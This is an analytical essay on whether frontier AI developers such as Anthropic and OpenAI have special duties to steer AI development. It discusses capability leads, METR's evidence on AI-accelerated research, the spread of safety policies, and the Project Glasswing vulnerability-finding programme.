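# Do organisations that control the leading AI system have special responsibilities for steering AI?

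## The question and the argument behind it

The leaders of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make proposals for the whole field as well as for their own products. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined possible laws to slow AI development. Hours later, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that every leading developer would share.

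Some readers will see such proposals as public-spirited, and others as a claim to power that nobody granted. The underlying moral and political question is whether controlling the most capable AI system gives an organisation duties over the pace and direction of AI that others lack. People who agree that advanced AI could do enormous harm can disagree about the answer, since they can consistently think that the job of restraining it belongs to legislatures, or to every developer equally, rather than to whoever is ahead.

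### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so California's lawmakers used computing power as a stand-in. Their Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These definitions don't depend on rank, so companies in first and fifth place have the same duties under the law if both pass the thresholds.

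Training gives a model its abilities. It begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over a vast body of data while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of that data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pre-training as the longest and most expensive stage. In later stages the developer shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by setting it tasks and reinforcing whatever led to a good score. The company can then use the model internally. It may later release the model, which means giving customers or the public access.

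A company can control the most capable system in the world before the public has used it. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. By Anthropic's own count, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive security project. A lead is therefore best measured as the time the nearest rival would need to match an organisation's best system, released or not. Senate Bill 53's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September 2026 that the safety frameworks of earlier years dealt mainly with the deployment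 of finished models, and that attention now has to shift to how companies develop and evaluate them.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and states that no such system exists yet. AI does already do part of this work. Anthropic credits its model Claude with more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, while people still choose which problems are worth working on. The company reported that figure itself, and concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan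 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports some outside evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

This matters for leadership because a short lead can become a wide gap in capability without getting any longer. If the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic reports, a rival three months behind has a model that can handle tasks about 60% as long. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lag would mean the rival's model could handle tasks only an eighth as long. It is uncertain whether anything like this will happen, but the possibility explains why people argue over the duties of a leader whose advantage today looks modest.

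### Who controls a system

"The organisation" is shorthand for several bodies that may want different things. Executives decide what to train and when to release it. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss them, at least on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within a week. Shareholders also have a say, and some companies have another body to protect a stated mission against commercial pressure. Anthropic created a trust with the power to elect directors, and OpenAI grew out of a non-profit that kept the power to appoint them.

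Governments can overrule all these bodies. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security concerns that it did not define, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. For a while, Anthropic did not decide who could use the models it had built.

Senate Bill 53 deals with layered ownership by defining an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. Such a definition can establish whose revenue counts towards a threshold, but it helps little if the chief executive wants to slow down and the shareholders do not. A duty on "the leader" has to fall on somebody able to carry it out, and a person who is willing to do so may be stopped by another body within the company.

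### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Steering means deliberately changing the pace, direction or terms of AI development beyond one's own products. A developer steers when it campaigns for a law, or when it publishes a safety technique in the hope that rivals will use it. Repairing its own model does not count as steering, and neither do unintended effects on other developers. These effects can be large, and a leading company that declines to steer will still affect everyone else's pace. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

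With that in hand, it helps to give separate names to three things people say about the leader:

- **The care claim:** the leader must take more care with its own system.
- **The steering claim:** the leader must help to steer the whole field.
- **The entitlement claim:** the leader has a right to steer the field.

The care claim is the least controversial. OpenAI accepted something like it in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* stated that the company's decisions would require much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies. But the need for care comes mostly from the system itself and only slightly from its developer being in the lead. The most capable model may be able to do harm that no earlier model could, and nobody has experience of running it. A developer in second place with a nearly identical model therefore has almost the same duty of care, and in September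 Altman said that "every frontier lab" has a duty to give the public confidence.

The steering claim is more ambitious, and the companies come close to making it but don't quite do so. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founding purpose was to reduce risk for everyone in the industry, beyond the models it builds itself. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. These passages state a purpose and an expectation. A company can aim to improve its industry without thinking it would be wrong not to try, and neither passage says that being in the lead creates an obligation.

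The companies mostly reject the entitlement claim. Altman has said that social choices should determine the direction of AI, rather than the wishes of some companies (reported by SiliconANGLE). OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects the idea that any one company or oligopoly should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society". The November essay also leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence (AI that is more intelligent than humans) should exceed people. But as Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the essay does not name anyone who would check that developers obey the limits. Leaving a decision to "society" without naming an institution that could make it may, in practice, leave much of it to the companies.

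Someone can accept the steering claim and reject the entitlement claim. For example, a drug company that discovers a danger common to a whole class of medicines ought to tell the regulator and probably its competitors, and we would blame it more for keeping quiet than we would blame a company that knew nothing. But it has no right to remove its competitors' pills from the shelves. Philosophers generally hold that whoever has a duty to do something is also permitted to do it, so if the steering claim is true, the leader may warn, publish and argue for a law. The claim doesn't oblige other people to go along with the result. To impose that obligation, the leader would need legitimacy, the right to exercise power over others, which is different from having the power or using it well.

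The confusion misleads both critics and supporters of these companies. Critics are right, I think most would grant, that nobody elected the companies, but they can conclude too quickly that the companies have no business speaking about the field at all. Supporters can start from a plausible duty to warn and end up giving the companies something close to a mandate to steer AI.

### The argument for a duty to steer

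Leverage is the ability to change what other developers, governments or users do. A special responsibility is a duty that an agent has because of its position, acts or promises, rather than a duty everyone has. For example, a lifeguard has a special responsibility to the swimmers on her beach. Company directors and financial advisers also have special responsibilities, since they exercise judgement over interests that other people cannot easily protect for themselves. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), their duties go beyond keeping contracts and avoiding harm.

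The argument for the steering claim then runs as follows:

1. Some organisation leads in AI capability.
2. A lead gives leverage that others lack.
3. Those with such leverage over grave outcomes have duties that others lack.
4. Those duties include steering as well as avoiding harm.

Therefore the leader has a special responsibility to steer.

Each premise faces a main objection:

- **Against (1):** American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", in Amodei's own words, so perhaps nobody leads for long enough to matter.
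- **Against (2):** A company can set an example from second place, while its efforts to stay first push everyone to go faster, as Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).
- **Against (3):** Being able to affect an outcome does not by itself make it one's job, least of all when governments have more power and a better claim to use it.
- **Against (4):** A company may owe the world careful conduct and nothing further, because steering other people is a task for politics.

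The conclusion follows only if "leverage" means the same thing throughout, and I expect this is where the argument most often goes wrong. Premise (2) is easy to support if any influence counts as leverage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that frontier firms are few and tend to lead their industry in capability, market share and resources, which gives weight to the practices they adopt. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push rivals to adopt them. As evidence, he says that when Anthropic was recruiting, rivals took an interest in a practice once candidates cited it as their reason for choosing the company. But premise (3) concerns leverage over grave outcomes, and rivals might copy many practices without making a catastrophe any less likely.

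A case from the start of December 2026 comes closer to what the argument requires, because it involved a warning about serious harm that could change what thousands of organisations do. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI joined six other companies and the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to withstand quantum computers. But Cloudflare and Oracle also signed, and neither is a leader in building AI models. Some of the leverage must have come from running much of the world's computing infrastructure, or simply from signing together.

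The word "others" in premise (3) also needs care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose median ratings put developers of general-purpose AI between "highly" and "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, and rated governments and other governance bodies similarly high. The survey is evidence of what informed people believe about developers as a class, so it lends little support to a duty that belongs to one leader alone. The premise would be more defensible as the claim that the leader has duties most organisations lack, which it may share with a close rival or a regulator.

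The argument depends most on premise (4), because the first three could all be true of a company that owed the world only extra caution. Such a company could meet its obligations by leaving the field, since it would then endanger nobody, but it would no longer be steering AI. A responsibility to steer requires the further claim that a company in the leader's position does wrong if it stands by while others build dangerously, even when its own conduct is faultless. Steering could also serve the company's own interests. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by a company for its own benefit. Even if the accusation is unfair in a given case, it is a reason to prefer forms of steering that outsiders can inspect and refuse.

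Even if all four premises hold, a stronger responsibility could override this one, and the argument does not by itself support the entitlement claim. If a premise fails, that would not free the companies of every special duty, because the argument is based only on their position. A developer in third place that has promised to submit to outside checks, for example, is bound by that promise whether or not it ever leads.

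## What it means to lead, and how long leads last

The argument's first premise is that some organisation leads in AI capability. Whether one does depends on what people count as capability, and on whether the runner-up is a week or a year behind.

### Five ways to be ahead

The most visible lead is in released models. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score per model. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the first time Anthropic had led since 2024. A later edition of the index reverses the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro on 161.3 and Fable 5 on 161.0. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others. The uncertainty ranges for the two models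 overlap almost completely (158 to 170 and 158 to 169), so it is sensible to treat them as tied.

The size of a lead can depend on how it is measured. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours. That was double the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by less than two points and scored slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6.

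A company can also lead with models that outsiders cannot use, as Anthropic showed when it held back Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three more unreleased models, which METR's report calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. It is unclear how far ahead they were. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above the company's earlier Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), suspects that this score understates the model's progress, because Model 2 made a much bigger jump on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. METR investigated only Anthropic, and OpenAI presumably has internal models of its own, so nobody outside the companies can currently measure a lead that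 includes unreleased systems.

Computing power gives a third ranking. Epoch estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but a gap that large would remain even if they were quite inaccurate. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, in August 2025, and scored three points higher. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek almost matched GPT-5's score with a model that took about a seventh of the computation. These figures cover only the training of single models. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so their total stock matters too.

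Revenue comes from what a company sells, so its best unreleased model may add nothing to it. A developer can also fall behind in revenue because it is being careful with a strong position by some other measure. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That is his own account, but The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

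The last kind of lead is in automating research, and it may matter most if recursive self-improvement arrives. Anthropic grades its own research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human oversight. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and no area had reached AL5. Anthropic devised the scale and published the results itself, and there is no common method for comparing companies. The closest to a comparison is one person's estimate in a forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. If that estimate is right, two companies whose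 released models tied in June differed in how much AI sped up their engineering.

There is no single ranking of AI companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep appearing near the top. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September that the two dominate the frontier on both benchmarks and revenue, and that others will struggle to catch them.

### How long first place lasts

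OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024, and first place then changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

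People often quote the seven weeks as if they were the tenure of a company, but they are the tenure of a model. A company that replaces its own best model adds to the count of handovers without losing anything. The record-holders between August 2025 and mid-June 2026, going by Epoch's later scores, were these:

| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
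| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

Only two of these six handovers moved the lead from one company to another. Google DeepMind held it for just over three weeks, and by these figures OpenAI held it for the rest of a ten-month period, much longer than seven weeks.

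The leader's position was not secure, though. The top score rose by about 1.3 points a month over this period, so the 0.3-point gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 was equal to about a week of progress. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was much wider in April, when GPT-5.5 Pro was five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. At the average pace, Anthropic would have needed nearly four months to close that gap, but it did so in under seven weeks. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview in April, so OpenAI may have been ahead only of Anthropic's best product on general sale that month, not its best system.

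Chinese developers were further back. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months before. The lag looks slightly longer for open models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Epoch warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores on the index. If the followers do this more than the leaders, the real lags are longer.

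All of this fits Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also means a typical lead is shorter than the time it takes to pass a law.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose again that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every four months. A model with a lead of *L* months can then complete tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as its nearest rival can, or about 1.7 times as long with a three-month lead.

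If the leader made no progress for six weeks while the follower carried on, it would lose half its lead and the factor would drop to 1.3. Six weeks is about the length of the delay Anthropic announced for its next model. Delaying one training run would probably shrink the lead by less, because other research continues in the meantime.

Next, suppose the leader is permanently 1.25 times as fast as the follower. Over a year, the follower makes 12 months of progress and the leader makes 15, measured at the follower's pace. A three-month lead therefore grows to six months, worth a factor of 2.8, and keeps growing by three months each year.

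If both companies get faster, the result depends on when each of them does so:

- **Both double their speed on the same day,** perhaps because both can use the same new tool. The follower can now cover the old three months of progress in six weeks. The lead has halved, and the ratio between the models is still 1.7.
- **Each doubles its speed on reaching a certain level of capability.** The leader gets there three months earlier and makes six months' worth of progress before the follower arrives. The follower then speeds up too and needs three months to cover that distance. The lead is exactly as long as before, but the ratio has gone from 1.7 to 2.8.

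AI can speed up research dramatically without making anyone's lead longer. A lead compounds only if being ahead makes the leader faster than the follower will be on reaching the same point, and if this advantage grows with the lead. Suppose the advantage is proportional to the lead, so that a three-month lead makes a company 25% faster than its rival and a six-month lead makes it 50% faster. A three-month lead would then grow to about eight months after one year and 22 after two. If the advantage stayed fixed at 25%, the lead would grow to six months and then nine. These numbers are invented to illustrate what someone has to believe to expect one company to pull away from the rest.

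### Whether leads compound

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other superiority great enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world. He argued that whether one project gains such an advantage depends largely on how long the transition to superintelligence takes, compared with the usual gap between competing projects. If it takes days or weeks, a project a few months ahead could finish before the next one begins. If it takes many years, rivals have time to catch up, copy or steal, and several projects will probably reach superintelligence at about the same time.

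A fast transition would need self-sustaining feedback, which depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. The next doubling will be harder, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. If it takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it will arrive in three quarters of the time, and progress will keep accelerating. If it takes three times as much research, it will take 1.5 times as long, and the feedback will fade out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models this problem. They consider whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. A doubling of research speed would not settle that, since it could equally be a one-off gain.

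METR's November report has the best outside evidence on the current pace of AI progress, at least at one company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the use of AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration, but was very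 uncertain about that number.

METR also saw no clear evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times as more detail came in. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was sceptical of similar surveys earlier in the year, since METR had previously found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. The central estimate may also be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. It could also be too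 low if growth has picked up again since.

Outsiders can't examine most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, and withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead. If a company can keep its methods secret, a follower that reaches the same capability won't automatically get the same boost, and this is one of the more realistic ways a lead could start to compound.

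Still, METR compared Anthropic with its own past. To show that a lead is compounding, one would have to compare Anthropic with its rivals, and Epoch's scores suggest it wasn't pulling away from OpenAI. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic's best released model was less than a point behind OpenAI's best. By June 2026 Anthropic had gained 11.4 points and OpenAI 10.8, and the two were level. If AI made Anthropic much faster over those months, something must have made OpenAI faster too, at least in the models it released.

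An earlier episode followed the same pattern. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1. That was about as good a head start as a company can hope for, but o1 led the Epoch index for only a little over three months before a newer model overtook it, which suggests that big advances have tended to spread quickly. The arrival of reasoning models doesn't explain away METR's result, because it happened during METR's baseline period.

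Leads could still start to compound in 2027. The comparison between companies covers only released models and stops in June, before Anthropic had finished training Models 2, 3 and 4. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way. If leads start to compound, the first signs will probably appear inside a company, and the public may learn of them months later. For now there is decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but little that it is lengthening the leader's lead.

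### One leader or a small group

One way to decide who counts as leading is to set a maximum time lag behind the top developer and include everyone within it. Based on Epoch's scores for mid-June 2026 and the average pace of progress over the preceding months, a three-month limit includes only OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-month limit adds Google DeepMind and Meta, while Alibaba misses it by about a tenth of a point, far less than the uncertainty in its score. xAI was around nine months behind, despite the amount of computation it had put into Grok 4.

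Any cutoff for which companies have special duties would be somewhat arbitrary, but there are good reasons not to limit them to the leader. If only the top company had these duties, they would have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in June 2026, and then back to OpenAI when Epoch re-estimated its scores, although neither company had done anything in between. A duty to steer AI, if there is one, must involve work that takes longer than seven weeks, such as negotiating with rivals or supporting a law. No company could plan that work if it might lose the duty at the next product launch, and each would be tempted to argue that another company was ahead.

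The first premise is therefore true if it means that a small group of organisations stays in the lead, but false if it means that one identifiable organisation does. On the evidence of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI formed the core of that group, and Google DeepMind was close enough to join them after one good release. A single leader could still emerge, most plausibly through unreleased models and private research methods. That company would know about its lead well before anyone else, and others would have to learn of it from the company or from an evaluator with access to several companies.

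## How a lead gives influence over the direction of AI

The argument's second premise is that a lead gives leverage that others lack. Anthropic and OpenAI have influence, but they also have money, customers and well-known executives, so the premise depends on how much of that influence comes from being ahead. Most of the ways a developer can affect the rest of the field require only being near the front. The main exception is deciding who gets a new capability first, but in the clearest case so far, a rival matched the capability within weeks.

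### The race to the top

Amodei helps create the recruiting effect behind his race to the top. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he writes that rivals almost always take an interest once a few recruits have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He stresses that the race to the top doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

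He also admits that although the strategy works better for the leading company, which can "pull others upward with more force", being ahead speeds up the whole field. A footnote adds that the strategy still works from further back, but less powerfully. Anthropic has sometimes put more weight on being ahead than this suggests. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose list of complaints included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed the company could have handled that one better.

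The comment and the footnote can't both be right, and the recruiting example supports the footnote. An engineer choosing an employer cares about pay, colleagues and the chance to work on very good models. A company can offer all of these if it is three weeks behind the leader, but probably not if it is three years behind.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic, in trying to stay ahead, induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks the practices Anthropic regards as the "top" are badly inadequate and so don't make up for the extra speed. He also argues that a company could pursue the strategy from second or joint first place, since Amodei concedes that it works from behind. His smaller worry about the recruiting example is that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, which could mislead rivals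 about what really attracts staff.

Settling for second place might slow the field less than Mowshowitz implies, because a runner-up three weeks behind puts the leader under almost as much pressure as the leader puts on the runner-up. To relieve that pressure, a company would have to fall further behind, and eventually it would lose the recruits and customers whose choices make rivals pay attention. Nobody knows how far behind it could fall before that happened. But the burden of proof is on Amodei, because he hasn't shown that moving from a close second to first adds enough influence to justify the added speed.

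The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res 2026). AI companies' leaders say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether that makes it moral to take part, but he is confident that anyone who takes part must also do everything they can to change the circumstances. On this view the race to the top is too modest an aim, since it could improve every company's conduct and still leave them all racing.

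### The spread of safety policies

Company safety policies are one test of whether rivals copy a good example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. Each promised to publish a policy by February 2025 that set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks within those limits. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies.

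This is quick for voluntary standards, and it supports Amodei's view. But Anthropic set the example during GPT-4's long run at the top of the Epoch index, so the best evidence that rivals follow Anthropic comes from a time when Anthropic was behind.

Companies also faced other pressures to publish safety policies. METR had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to several companies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments set a deadline. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates are much more likely to have published policies because governments asked than because they were competing with Anthropic for staff. Government requests did not always succeed, however, as Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul but was not among METR's 12.

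The companies mostly copied the form of Anthropic's policy, with its capability thresholds and tests, but the promise to stop has not lasted as well. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its own unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility, but rivals can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones. The practice of publishing a policy has lasted better, partly because Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to do so.

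### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

If only one company has a capability, it can decide who else gets to use it. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

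Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an alternative to general release. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several other partners would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that this was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether, and that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself.

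The strongest evidence of a jump in ability came from a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos turned a crash into a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so twice. But as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out, Anthropic designed the test, removed some of the browser's defences and started each attempt from a known crash. Nobody had independently replicated the result.

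In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, The Next Web reports, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This was a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

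### What defenders gained

The large partners seem to have gained the most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't see most of what the partners fixed in their own software, so the full benefit could be much larger than the public record suggests, or somewhat smaller than Anthropic's totals suggest.

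Open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, offers a better check. Anthropic scanned it with Mythos and publishes running totals. Help Net Security gives the figures for May, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) those for November:

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
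| Share of checked flaws that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, twice the share in May, but under 2% of all candidates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. According to KIberblick, the figure is lower because VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed" and left out other flaws for which maintainers had released a patch.

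VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if Glasswing had achieved its aim of repairing flaws before anyone attacked them.

The criticism of the model's judgement is harder to answer. Of the first 27 open-source flaws to receive an entry in the standard public catalogue, Mythos had rated eight as critical, and reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanner. Volunteers did much of the checking, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A leader can choose who gets a capability first but can't make the recipients quicker at using it.

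### How long the head start lasted, and what it cost

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the attack in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. That difference is far too small to show which model is better at the task. The simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-guarded one.

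Defenders kept much of their head start only because OpenAI was careful too. It put strict safeguards on the public versions of its models and offered less restricted ones to vetted defenders. If it had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's caution would have given defenders little more than two weeks, plus the few weeks of early access that some partners had before the announcement. A head start lasts only until a careless company catches up, so the leader's control over access depends on how its closest competitors behave. By October, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”* (2026), Anthropic was saying that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The restriction on Mythos was also imperfect, as an unauthorised group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to the blog Tech Trenches.

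OpenAI's restrictions may not be an example of a race to the top. Only about a week after the Mythos announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* was already reporting that OpenAI planned to limit a cybersecurity product to a small group of partners. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or both companies may have reacted in the same way to the same danger.

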